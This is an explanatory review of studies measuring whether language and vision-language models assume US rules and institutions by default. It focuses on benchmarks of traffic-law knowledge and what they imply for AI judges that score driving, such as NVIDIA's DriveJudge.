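*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) presents LocQA, a test built from 44 questions whose answers depend on the country but which don't name one. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and answered them for 49 locales. Each locale is a country paired with one of its languages, so the United States counts once for English and once for Spanish. Several questions concern the road: whether drivers may turn right on red by default, whether jaywalking can bring a fine, and what shape a stop sign is.

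The researchers asked 32 models the questions without further instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read each response and listed the country-specific answers it contained. People checked 80 of these readings and agreed with 92% of them.

A simple count of American answers would overstate the bias, because some of them are also right elsewhere. The legal drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well as in the United States, so a model that answers "21" in Indonesian may just be correct. LocQA's measure of US bias subtracts such coincidences. For one language it is:

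B = (1/44) Σ (u − e), summed over the 44 questions

- u is 1 if the response includes the US answer, and 0 if it does not.
- e is the share of that language's locales where the US answer is also the correct local one.

For the question about turning right on red, LocQA's Chinese version covers mainland China, which allows the turn, and Singapore, which does not. The US answer, "yes", is therefore right in half the locales, so e is 0.5. A "yes" in Chinese adds 0.5 to the sum, and a "no" subtracts 0.5. The German version covers Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which all forbid the turn by default, so e is 0 and a "yes" adds 1.

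The item works less well in Japanese because a literal translation still describes a right turn, which is a different manoeuvre in Japan, where traffic keeps left.

Mor-Lan and colleagues found a mean bias of 0.24 across the 11 languages other than English, with the US answer appearing in 50% of responses, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence. Model scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. A model can score low without being neutral, because 18% of responses contained no usable answer and models that gave usable answers less often tended to score lower. The ranking of models changed little when the researchers excluded those responses.

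### How the American answer gets in

The US answer can appear beside the local one or replace it. Mor-Lan and colleagues separated these cases:

| Type | What happened | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | The response gave the local answer and added the US one | Asked in Korean for "my" telephone country code, a model listed Korea's, the US one and Japan's | 17.5% |
| Selection | The response gave the US answer, which is right in only some of the language's countries | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model answered 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number | 8.7% |
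| Erasure | The US answer replaced the local one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the American one | 6.5% |

For a driving judge, intrusion might be harmless. If the judge correctly ruled that a car in Munich was driven lawfully, the verdict would still be correct if it added that Texas would fine the driver. Selection and erasure are more worrying because they would change the verdict. Together they made up about 15% of responses, compared with the headline figure of 50%.

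Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a model that continues text into one that follows requests. The tuned versions had a higher US bias in every model family, and larger models had a higher bias than smaller ones. But tuned models also gave more answers per question, and the increase in answers was strongly correlated with the increase in bias (0.95). Since the measure counts any response that includes the US answer, a longer list can raise the score even if the local answer comes first.

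The result shows which country the models tended to add when they offered alternatives, so it does not show that instruction tuning would make a judge's single verdict more American.

LocQA's scores by topic are a poor guide to bias on traffic law. The "law" group had a bias of only 0.05, but it had just three questions, and the US answer was correct locally more than half the time. The question about turning on red is in a group on the state and country, which had a bias of 0.30 but also includes questions about the national anthem and the type of electric plug.

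Models also favoured some countries over others that share a language. Mor-Lan and colleagues scored each locale by comparing how often its answers appeared with how often they would appear if the model treated the locales equally. Locales with more speakers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.64 between the score and the logarithm of the number of speakers. In English, answers for the United States appeared too often, and those for Australia, New Zealand and South Africa too rarely. In French, answers for France appeared too often, and those for Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo too rarely.

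### A default that changes with the language

Wang and Suresh (2026), of Brown University, found in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* that the country models assumed by default changed with the language of the prompt. They wrote 60 short prompts on public rules and services, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", and removed anything that pointed to a country. Seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones, answered each prompt in English and in Mandarin.

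Each model did this under three conditions: with no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question), with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. This produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator labelled each one by the country whose institutions it mainly described. A second person relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83%.

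The table pools the seven models. The remaining responses compared several countries, spoke in general terms, described some other country or did not answer.

| Instruction | English prompt, US rules | English prompt, Chinese rules | Chinese prompt, Chinese rules | Chinese prompt, US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.6% | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| Be helpful and concise | 25.2% | 0.7% | 45.2% | 1.4% |
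| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 0.7% | 53.3% | 2.4% |

Asking the models for one answer tripled the share of English responses that assumed the US. It hardly changed the share of Chinese-language responses that assumed China, and most of the other Chinese-language responses stayed general.

A driving judge is closer to the single-answer condition than to an ordinary chat, since it must return a verdict and usually cannot reply that the answer depends on the country. But the 74.5% figure does not estimate how often a judge would apply American traffic law, because the models had to explain topics, not judge facts, and none of the topics concerned traffic rules.

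The developer's home country did not determine which country's rules a model described by default. When told in English to give one answer, the Chinese-developed models described US rules 81% of the time, compared with 70% for the American ones. When the American models got the same instruction in Chinese, none of their 240 responses described US rules.

Wang and Suresh suggest that English text about income tax or labour unions mostly concerns American institutions, while Chinese text mostly concerns those of mainland China. Human feedback during training may add to the American default in English. Their audit cannot separate these causes from differences in translation or hidden instructions from the provider. It also covers only two languages, and its prompts are bare noun phrases, unlike most real requests for help.

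### How both findings can hold

LocQA found too many American answers in languages other than English, while Wang and Suresh found almost no American frameworks in responses to Chinese prompts. Much of this difference could come from how they classified responses. The Korean response that listed three telephone codes would count as a US answer in LocQA, but Wang and Suresh would label it as covering several countries. They gave that label to about 12% of their Chinese responses without a system prompt, and some of those may have included the United States.

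The choice of languages also matters. LocQA's figure is an average over 11 languages, which could hide a low score in one of them. Chinese may also be an unusually strong clue to a country, because so much Chinese writing about public institutions concerns one state, while similar writing in Spanish or French concerns many.

English prompts cannot distinguish the two explanations, because a model that always defaults to America and one that follows the prompt's language would both describe American rules. In Chinese, where the two explanations predict different answers, the responses mostly followed the language. LocQA suggests that models do not do this reliably in every language, since the American answer sometimes replaced the local one entirely.

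Most plausibly, the language of a prompt narrows the set of countries a model might assume, the model favours larger countries within that set, and it often assumes the United States even when that country is outside the set. All three effects favour American rules when the prompt is in English. Engineers in Munich may well write a judge's prompt in English even if the car drives only in Bavaria. A German prompt might shift the default towards Germany, but no choice of language would indicate whether the rules of Texas or New York apply.

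An AI safety judge also receives images, unlike the text models in these two studies. German road signs might influence the judge more than an English prompt does, or it might read the signs correctly and still apply American rules. Neither study can show which is true, so direct evidence has to come from models that are given road scenes.

### When real users leave out the place

People often ask chatbots questions without saying where they live. Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WILDSEEK*, collected about 3,000 English questions that people had put to chatbots, and scored the responses of three commercial models. GPT-5.4-mini did the scoring, so this is a case of a pretrained judge at work, though it judged text rather than driving. Its rubric for US bias has three steps:

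1. Look for a sign of the place in the question, such as a country's name, its currency or a programme like Medicare or the British NHS.
2. If there is none, look in the response for American agencies, dollar amounts, legal concepts or professional standards presented as normal everywhere.
3. Fail the response if it contains any of these without clearly saying that they are American.

If the question does point to another country, the response passes by using that country's framework.

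Without web search, GPT-5.4 failed on 3% to 5% of responses, depending on the type of question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on about 10% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on about 14%. With search, Gemini's failure rate fell to about 9%, but GPT-5.4's rose to between 8% and 10%, and Claude's doubled to about 21%. Perhaps English searches return many American pages, though Ceron and colleagues did not test that explanation. A judge that searched the open web for traffic rules could have the same problem, but one that searched only the local rulebook would not.

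These rates are much lower than Wang and Suresh's, partly because many ordinary questions have the same answer everywhere. They are also rough, because two human annotators agreed only weakly on what counted as US bias, with a kappa of 0.28 before discussion and 0.40 afterwards. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement.

In one example from the dataset, somebody asked whether government agencies hire trainee appraisers, and the response listed American federal agencies such as the tax service. The rubric fails the response because it doesn't state its assumption about the country, whether or not that assumption was right. People might dispute such a case, since the list may have been exactly what the person wanted. The same test would suit a driving judge, because a developer can check "illegal under Texas law" more easily than "illegal".

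### Knowing a rule and choosing to apply it

Suppose a judge rules that a car in Munich broke the law by passing a stopped school bus at walking pace. The judge may never have learned the German rule, or it may have learned the rule but applied the American one because nothing in the prompt pointed to Germany. Adding "Munich, Germany" to the prompt could correct the error only in the second case.

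Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, give an example in which GPT-4o had a local fact but did not use it until the question named the country. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, the model answered orange, but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green.

To measure this gap, the researchers gave models two-option questions about names, cities and culture. They asked each question in English after a statement such as "I live in Turkey", and in the local language with no country named. Accuracy was higher with the explicit statement, by 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for the 8B version. These are old models, and the questions were not about law. Putting a single local word in front of the question, such as the name of a dish or a city, closed much of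 the gap. A street sign in an image might give a VLM the same kind of clue.

More recent models still lose accuracy when the language of a question no longer hints at the country. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) translated exam questions from 86 countries into English, including some from driving-licence tests. Some answers depend on the country, such as speed limits, while others, such as those in mathematics, are the same everywhere.

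| Model | Answer varies by country: local language → English | Same answer everywhere: local language → English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.9% → 67.7% | 77.0% → 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.7% → 69.7% | 81.1% → 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% → 71.6% | 78.7% → 76.0% |

Claude lost eight points on the questions that depend on the country and only one on the others, which suggests that it used the language to infer the country. The difference is much smaller for the other two models, and faulty translation could explain some of it. Romanou and colleagues exclude the country-dependent questions from their analysis of missing knowledge, because a wrong answer may come from assuming the wrong jurisdiction.

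*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a model can work out where a user comes from and still not adapt its response. Its test includes units of measurement but leaves out distance and size for Britain, where even this simple norm varies, with road signs in miles and shorter lengths often measured in metres.

Naming the place does not remove every American answer. When Mor-Lan and colleagues added a line such as "Locale: Mexico" to their questions, mistakes by the more accurate models were more likely to involve the US answer than mistakes by the less accurate ones. Among models with over 70% accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and the share of mistakes involving the US answer was 0.64. A strong model's rare errors about a Mexican road might therefore tend to follow American rules. The count of mistakes involving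 the US answer is slightly too broad, because it includes wrong answers that mentioned the US rule only for comparison.

The latest models can do very well on legal questions when the jurisdiction is named. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. It covered fields such as contract and family law, but not traffic law. When a question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right conclusion 98% to 100% of the time. The questions may have been easier than most, because the researchers kept only those on which three other models had agreed.

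In a harder task, the models had to match conclusions from a pool to three jurisdictions. Claude matched all three correctly 87% of the time, and GPT-5.6 only 44%. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to models attaching a conclusion to the wrong legal system. That explanation fits the results for GLM-5.2, which got each jurisdiction right 78% to 88% of the time but all three only 63% of the time. This would happen if it often swapped two conclusions and got the third right. The explanation fits GPT-5.6 less well, because it got each jurisdiction right only 47% to 51% of the time, so when it failed, it usually got nearly everything wrong. A problem with the format of its answers could also produce that pattern.

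### Wrong about the right city's law

A model can also choose the right jurisdiction and then get its law wrong. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from an online advice forum, removed clues to the country, and asked three models about each problem as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to cite a law and summarize it. Lawyers then checked the summaries against the cited passages.

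| Place | Summaries with any error | Crime and traffic, any error | Crime and traffic, major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 41% | 11% |
| London | 55% | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 68% | 52% |

The standard was strict, so citing the wrong subsection counted as a minor error even if everything else was accurate. The models date from late 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. Each crime and traffic figure is based on 25 problems, which mix driving offences with other crimes.

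The models' citations suggest that the ranking has another explanation, although it looks like an American default. The models cited nonexistent laws in only 0.5% of cases, and the laws they cited most often belonged to the right place. For crime and traffic problems in Sydney, they most often cited the Road Rules of New South Wales. When they made mistakes, they had usually misdescribed a passage or cited the wrong one.

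Curran and colleagues think the amount of text about each law may explain the gap. The models made errors 39% of the time when they cited Australia's national employment act, while all 32 summaries citing the New South Wales residential tenancies act, which covers a single state, contained an error. The researchers could not test this explanation directly because they did not have the training data. If they are right, a judge would be least reliable on the rules of small jurisdictions, and naming Sydney in the prompt would tell it which rules to apply but not what they are.

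## How well driving models apply each country's rules

Vision-language models that look at road scenes know some countries' driving rules much better than others, but they do not always do best on US rules. The models tested answered questions about driving, mostly multiple-choice, and none of them scored a drive. A pretrained judge needs the same knowledge, so its mistakes may follow a similar pattern, but these results do not measure its error rate.

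### Six countries, never named

GeoDrive-Bench (Ma and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest of these tests to what a judge faces when it receives pictures but no location. Its pictures come from six public driving datasets, one each from China, India, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer it from the picture.

The researchers began with 13 kinds of situation in which national rules or habits differ, such as turning on red, entering a roundabout, or meeting a bus that is pulling out from its stop. An object detector searched the datasets for frames containing the relevant objects, such as a traffic light and a crossing. A large vision-language model then kept the frames that matched the situation and wrote a structured description of each scene. The questions combine that description with a handbook of the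 country's rules. Each question has four options, and the wrong ones include actions that would be right in another country.

The researchers swapped in the rules of the other five countries and kept a question if its answer changed under at least one of them. Under this lenient filter, a Japanese question could pass because India's rule differs, even if the American rule gives the same answer as the Japanese one. A model that applied American law everywhere would get that question right.

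The 5,053 questions cover four tasks. Perception questions ask what is in the scene, prediction questions ask what other road users will do, and planning questions ask what the car should do. Region questions ask about a rule or convention of the country shown, such as the colour of its number plates, and the answer may not be visible in the picture.

Ma and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when it had to answer with a single letter. The last column shows its average accuracy across the four tasks, weighted by the number of questions in each.

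| Country | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Region | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 90.2% | 67.6% | 76.2% | 48.1% | 70% |
| United States | 97.0% | 66.7% | 67.0% | 47.1% | 69% |
| China | 74.7% | 62.9% | 75.2% | 40.5% | 64% |
| United Kingdom | 85.0% | 54.0% | 65.8% | 30.0% | 60% |
| Singapore | 79.0% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 30.5% | 59% |
| Japan | 16.4% | 45.2% | 77.5% | 26.7% | 34% |

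The gap between 97.0% and 16.4% on perception is the benchmark's most striking result. Ma and colleagues conclude that models do well in places that resemble their training data and badly in distinctive ones. Six of the seven models had their highest perception score in the United States, which is consistent with that conclusion.

The seven models did not consistently score highest on American questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better on India than on the United States overall, and its best planning score was for Japan. Five models scored higher on Japanese planning questions than on American ones. The region questions are the closest to a direct test of local rules, and just three models scored highest on the American ones. Only Gemma3-12B got more than 60% of the American region questions right.

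### Is the Japanese gap mostly one sign?

On Japanese perception, five of the seven models scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, and LLaVA-1.6-7B scored only 2.0%. Guessing would not produce a score that low, so the models must have picked particular wrong options more often than chance.

The Japanese stop sign is a likely cause of the gap. It is a red triangle pointing down, while the other five countries use an octagon for "stop" and a downward triangle for "give way". Ma and colleagues cite it as an example of a sign that models detect but do not connect with the right rule, and they describe the Japanese questions as mostly about road signs. If a large share of the perception questions show this sign, misinterpreting it could account for most of the gap. This is an inference, because they do not break the scores down by sign.

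A model that mistook Japan's triangular stop sign for a give-way sign would be following the rule of all five other countries, so the mistake would not show a specifically American default. A judge that made this mistake could still approve of a car that slowed down at the sign but did not stop.

Perception questions for Japan also have a disproportionate effect on the benchmark's totals. Judging from the published percentages, there are 495 of them, compared with 197 for the United States. Without the perception questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap between the United States and Japan shrinks from 35 points to 11.

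Even so, all seven models scored lower on Japan than on any other country when predicting what other road users would do. Some of those questions may involve the same stop sign, but the published scores don't show this either.

### Giving the model a rule

With the relevant handbook passage in the prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on Japanese perception rose from 16.4% to 82.4%, and InternVL3-8B's rose from 17.6% to 95.8%. Both models could evidently extract enough information from the picture to answer once the prompt included the rule.

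With the rule-given prompt, accuracy across all questions rose from 57.9% to 70.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 61.0% to 77.2% for InternVL3-8B. Japanese perception questions account for about half of each gain, so the prompt may not help as much elsewhere. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 53.6% on Indian planning and from 74.7% to 64.7% on Chinese perception. The prompt also told the model to work through four steps before answering, so the rule itself may not have caused those losses.

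Ma and colleagues then replaced the right passage with an irrelevant one from elsewhere in the same country's handbook. The next table compares the results across all questions. The figures for an irrelevant rule are weighted averages of the published scores for the four tasks.

| Model | No rule | Irrelevant rule | Right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1% | 57.3% | 72.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0% | 57.0% | 77.2% |
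| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8% | 57.8% | 77.7% |

The researchers compare the last two columns and conclude that models treat a supplied rule as authoritative without checking whether it fits the scene. The first column suggests a milder reading. An irrelevant rule lowered these models' scores by only one to four points compared with no rule, so it mostly just failed to help.

A rule from the wrong country could mislead a model more than an irrelevant passage would. A model judging a car waiting at a red light can easily ignore a passage about parking. But the Texas rule on turning right on red seems to apply to the same scene in Munich, where it gives the wrong answer. The experiment did not include substitutions of this kind, although a judge would face them if its operator loaded the wrong country's law.

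Replacing the single passage with a whole handbook also affected some models more than others. InternVL3-8B and Gemma3-12B did about as well with either. Qwen3-VL-8B's planning score fell from 83.3% with the passage to 51.5% with the handbook, so operators should test their model before pasting in an entire traffic code.

### When reasoning makes it worse

Reasoning before answering often made models less accurate in GeoDrive-Bench, although many developers ask a judge to explain its verdict partly in the hope of improving it. Five of the seven models lost accuracy when they had to reason first without being given a rule, and the two weakest gained about a point. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 58.8% to 50.5% overall, and from 63.1% to 35.8% on British planning questions.

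Ma and colleagues call this free-form reasoning, but their prompt told the model to name the likely country, state that country's rule, describe what it saw, and then choose an option. If the model stated a false rule, that could lead it to the wrong option when it might have chosen correctly without that step. The researchers also limited each response to 512 tokens, which could have cut some answers short.

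Reasoning seems to be much less of a problem when the model is given the law. The prompt that supplied the rule also asked for reasoning in four steps, and all seven models got their best overall scores with it. DriveReg, which retrieves local regulations, also did better when step-by-step reasoning was added to the retrieved rules. An operator who wants a judge to give reasons should therefore also supply the rule.

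### The right country and the wrong rule

To find out why models failed, Ma and colleagues sorted about 500 wrong answers by hand. The answers came from InternVL3-8B and the version of it trained with DriveOPD, and each included the model's written reasoning. The error categories were a misread picture, a wrong guess at the country, faulty reasoning, and a "cultural rule gap", in which the model recognises the scene but does not apply the local rule.

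Rule gaps made up 84% of the original model's sampled errors on Japan, 77% on India and 69% on China, so guessing the wrong country was a minor problem there. If the same is true of a judge, adding "Japan" to the prompt would help less than adding the Japanese rule.

In one example, InternVL3-8B was asked what kind of sign warns drivers of a school or children ahead in the country shown. It identified Britain, India and China from the street scenes, but each time it chose a yellow diamond with a black symbol. That sign is correct in Japan, but Britain and India use a triangle with a red border, and China uses a yellow triangle.

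InternVL3-8B gave the same answer for a street in the United States, where it is also wrong. Most American warning signs are yellow diamonds, but American school signs are five-sided and fluorescent yellow-green. The model seems to have used a generic warning sign everywhere rather than defaulting to the American school sign.

The model made other mistakes about the United States. It described American number plates as typically black with white or silver characters, although each state designs its own. When shown an American junction with traffic lights, it chose an option that described four-way stops as uncommon. These mistakes suggest that the model does not know American rules well enough to impose them on other countries.

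The sorting relied on the models' written explanations, which may not reveal what led to an answer. In one Indian case, InternVL3-8B correctly wrote that private cars have white plates with black characters and that the plates in the picture matched, but then chose a different option. The categories also do not record whose rule the model applied. An error on a Japanese street counts as a rule gap whether the model followed American law, Chinese law or a rule that no country has.

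### Answering without the picture

Ma and colleagues also asked the same questions without the pictures. Gemma3-12B still got 45.5% right, Qwen3-VL-8B 47.2% and InternVL3-8B 48.5%, nearly double what guessing would give. With the pictures, these three models scored about 60%. LLaVA-1.6-7B hardly used the pictures, scoring 40.5% without them and 42.2% with them.

Part of the explanation is that cautious answers, such as slowing down or giving way, are right for many driving questions, and a model can choose them without knowing what is in front of the car. LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 85.0% on planning in Japan but 2.0% on perception there. It probably did not understand Japanese roads well enough to drive on them if it could not tell what was there.

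Caution might also explain why so many models did better on Japanese planning than on American planning. On the question about turning on red, a model that always waited at a red light would do well on the Japanese version and badly on the American one, where the benchmark expects the car to stop and then turn. So although the planning scores are good evidence that the models don't simply default to American rules, they do little to show that the models know Japanese law.

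If an AI judge faulted a car in Munich for creeping past a stopped school bus, it might be applying American law, or it might just have a general bias toward stopping. The verdict would be the same either way, so the bias could be mistaken for a default to American rules.

The test without pictures also casts doubt on the gains from supplying a rule. Gemma3-12B, InternVL3-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 65% to 66% of questions correctly with the rule and no picture, more than with the picture and no rule. The supplied passage was the one the question was based on, so a model could often match its wording to an option without using the picture. A judge has the harder task of deciding whether the rule applies to what the car did, without a list of options to match.

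### When the prompt names the country

Some of these errors could come from models not knowing which country the scene is in. *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by naming the country in every question. The paper, led by a different Ma and presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR, uses about 70,000 multiple-choice questions built from the traffic rules of five countries. A simulator drew the scenes, and each model saw four frames.

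The researchers split each country's manuals and codes into single rules that link a situation to an action. The easiest questions test one rule. Others combine two or more rules that a driver can obey together, and the hardest involve conflicting rules, where one requires an action that another forbids. In one example, a crash blocks the car's lane and the only way round is across a solid line. Speed rules conflict if no speed satisfies both, such as a minimum of 110 km/h and a maximum of 30 km/h in thick fog.

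The results by country come from *Supplementary Material for DriveCombo* by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, who averaged the scores of eight open models and six proprietary ones.

| Country | Open models, one rule | Proprietary models, one rule | Proprietary models, conflicting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 71.4% | 86.3% | 42.7% |
| China | 72.4% | 85.9% | 42.4% |
| United Kingdom | 70.1% | 83.6% | 41.3% |
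| Australia | 61.8% | 79.1% | 37.9% |
| Japan | 63.6% | 73.9% | 37.3% |

The models did almost equally well on China and the United States, and the open models did slightly better on China. If models knew only American rules and applied them everywhere, they should have done much worse on China. The developers' nationality does not explain the result, because the six proprietary models were made by American companies (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic).

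The side of the road a country drives on does not explain the ranking either. Britain, Australia and Japan all drive on the left, but the proprietary models scored less than three points lower for Britain than for the United States, seven points lower for Australia and twelve points lower for Japan. Whether a country speaks English does not explain the ranking, since the open models did worse on Australia than on Japan.

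The amount of text about each country's rules might explain more of the pattern. Curran and colleagues suggested this explanation for text models' errors about laws in Sydney, but nobody has tested it on DriveCombo. Alternatively, the Japanese and Australian questions may be harder. DriveCombo bases each country's questions on its own rules, so the sets do not match. Thirty human drivers answered 100 questions at each level and got more than 98% right, but that overall figure cannot show whether one country's questions were harder for a model.

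Combining rules lowered scores far more than changing countries did. On American questions, the proprietary models scored 86.3% with a single rule but 42.7% when rules conflicted. The gap between the United States and Japan narrowed from about 12 points to 5, although scores closer to the 25% expected from guessing leave less room for a gap. On conflict questions with five rules, the best model, GPT-5 Pro, scored only 34.8%.

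Several rules often apply at once on real streets. Outside a school, a judge may have to consider a stopped bus, a median, a reduced speed limit and a police officer's hand signal.

### Older tests and American material

*Can LVLMs Obtain a Driver's License?* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which used an earlier and broader dataset, also found no consistent American advantage. The dataset, IDKB, has more than a million entries, drawn from 15 countries' driving handbooks and theory-test questions and from simulated scenes with traffic signs. As in DriveCombo, the prompt named the country.

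The 15 models tested had very different strengths. GPT-4o scored over 80% on British multiple-choice questions but did poorly on Japanese ones. Three smaller open models did exceptionally well on the Japanese questions. Some models scored zero on Japan, Korea or Spain.

A score of zero probably reflects language or answer format more than knowledge of traffic law. IDKB's questions for Japan are in Japanese and those for Spain are in Spanish, so a model could fail them without misunderstanding the traffic rules. The amount of material also varies widely by country, with about 227,000 entries for the United States and 5,000 for India. The models tested are now old, and IDKB is mainly useful as a warning against treating a country's score as a measure of how well a model knows that country's rules.

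Lu and colleagues found that when models had to answer in their own words, they were weaker on laws and regulations than on driving technique and defensive driving. General good sense about driving carries over between countries much more easily than law does, and it would let a judge sound competent in a place whose rules it had never learned.

Other tests cover only American rules. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) introduces DriveQA, which draws on the official driver's handbooks of all 50 states and the District of Columbia and adds 220 American road signs to a simulator. The paper calls the dataset US-centric. GPT-4o got 92% of the text questions right when it could reason and search the handbooks, and about 94% of the sign questions.

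A developer in Munich could learn very little from those scores, even though they look good enough for a driving licence. They are not uniformly good even for the United States. GPT-4o got only 51% to 60% on pictures of junctions where it had to work out who had priority. When Wei and colleagues replaced the wrong options with more tempting ones, its score on signs fell from 94% to 79%. A similar error rate on German junctions would therefore not be evidence that a model applies American rules by default.

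Pooling the states creates a smaller version of the same problem. GPT-4o scored only 77% on questions about speed and distance limits, well below its average. Wei and colleagues attribute the models' trouble with these questions to weak numerical reasoning. Another possible cause is that each search covered every state's handbook, so a question based on one state's limit could have retrieved a passage from another's.

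### Who decided the right answers

The scores depend on answer keys that models helped to write. Ma and colleagues had experts review a tenth of GeoDrive-Bench's filtered draft questions. They then adjusted a checking prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 until Claude agreed with the experts 91% of the time. Claude checked all 5,873 drafts with that prompt, and people reviewed the doubtful cases. At that rate, Claude and the experts would disagree on about 500 drafts. That many errors could not produce an 80-point gap, but they could easily change the order of countries that are a few points apart.

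The benchmark's rules come partly from Wikipedia, the regional descriptions released with LLaDA, and earlier research on driving cultures, and they are not always consistent. Its list of situations requires drivers in India to wait at a red light before turning left unless a sign or an arrow lets them go, but its handbook for India generally allows left turns on red unless a sign forbids them. A model that follows the handbook could therefore lose marks on one of the best-known differences between countries.

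DriveCombo's checks are less independent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, and a question was accepted only if Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Pro all approved it. All three were also among the six proprietary models tested. They could see the rule while checking, which makes a shared mistake less likely, but questions that confused them were less likely to be accepted. That could raise the proprietary models' scores compared with those of the open models. People checked a random 5% of the accepted questions.

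Some of the published examples have visible faults. One question is about what the car should do when it is following a slow vehicle on a clear road. The rule behind the question permits overtaking but does not require it, so staying behind would also be lawful. Another question, about the maximum speed, is based partly on a rule for thick fog, but the scene description does not mention fog.

The answer key for conflicting rules may itself contain a home-country default. Ma, Zhang and colleagues ranked the rules in a fixed order, with pedestrian safety first, then making way for emergency vehicles, then the instructions of officers at the scene, then traffic lights. They cite two Chinese traffic laws for this order. Other countries may well agree with most of it, but a model that correctly applied a different British or Australian priority would be marked wrong.

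GeoDrive-Bench's results are also limited because they cover only fairly small models. Ma and colleagues left out proprietary models because they wanted ones they could study and retrain. Within a model family, larger models do clearly better. On DriveCombo questions that combined three compatible rules about fixed features such as signs, Qwen3-VL scored 52% with 2 billion parameters, 63% with 8 billion and 70% with 32 billion.

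Every off-the-shelf model in these four tests dates from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably answer questions about local law better, since they scored high on Yang and colleagues' legal questions, but those questions had no pictures. A current model might correctly answer that Japanese drivers must halt at a stop sign and still mistake Japan's stop sign, a red triangle, for a give-way sign.

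## How to test a judge for a home-country default

NVIDIA's DriveJudge, published in June 2026, scores driving instead of answering questions about it. In the prompt, Sun and colleagues tell the model that all visible signs and road markings "follow U.S. traffic rules". This makes DriveJudge a useful case for studying where a judge gets its norms and how a tester could tell whether those norms belong to the wrong country.

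### How DriveJudge reaches a score

DriveJudge leaves the measuring to code. It uses seven checks from EPDMS, the rule-based driving score: collision, drivable area, driving direction, time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort. A vision-language model looks at four frames from a clip, each with a front camera picture beside an overhead drawing, and with the car's path marked on both. The model does not grade the driving. It labels each check "Useful" or "Questionable" for that scene, and the code computes a score from the useful ones:

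S = Π (gs + 1 − g) × Σ gws / Σ gw

- s is the car's mark on a check, from 0 to 1.
- g is 1 if the model calls the check useful and 0 if it calls it questionable.
- w is the weight of the check.
- The product Π covers collision, drivable area and driving direction. The sums cover the other four checks.

Suppose a car crosses into the oncoming lane to get around roadworks and scores 0 for driving direction. Because the overall score is multiplied by this factor, it is also 0 unless the model sets the check aside. Setting it aside changes the factor to 1, so the car can still get full marks. In one such example, EPDMS penalized the car heavily, while DriveJudge gave it 1.00.

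The model learned from human judgments when to set checks aside. Sun and colleagues picked out stretches of human driving that had scored badly on the rules, and annotators decided whether each one was reasonable in context. This produced 10,732 labelled segments, which were cut into 33,577 two-second windows; 15.3% of the windows showed bad driving. If the annotators approved of driving that had failed a check, training taught the model to label that check questionable in such a scene. A second training stage rewarded the model for scoring two possible paths in the same order as a human label.

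On 1,083 test windows, DriveJudge reached an AUC of 78.9, while EPDMS, which uses fixed rules, reached 57.7. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen reasonable drive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so guessing gives 50.

The labels were essential to that result. A smaller version of DriveJudge scored 56.1 before training on them, slightly worse than the fixed rules, and 78.0 afterward. But the labels were not sufficient on their own, since a simple classifier that learned to choose checks from the same labels scored only 55.1. The finished judge's norms could therefore come from its pretraining, the annotators, or both, and the results are not broken down by country.

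### Is the prompt wrong about the footage?

DriveJudge's labelled clips come from a public NVIDIA dataset, PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles. The dataset contains 1,727 hours of driving in 25 countries, according to NVIDIA's *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026). NVIDIA had earlier announced that its driving clips would cover the United States and two dozen European countries.

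Sun and colleagues do not describe filtering by country. Unless their selection happened to leave only American clips, the line about US rules is false for some of the clips. This mismatch is likely but unconfirmed, because they do not report where the labelled windows were recorded.

The same passage of the prompt also says that vehicles drive on the right, which may well be true of the clips. *Fine-Grained Ego-Vehicle Action Recognition from Driving Video* (2026) combined footage from seven datasets, including NVIDIA's, and its only left-hand traffic was about 0.8 hours from Singapore, which did not come from NVIDIA's dataset.

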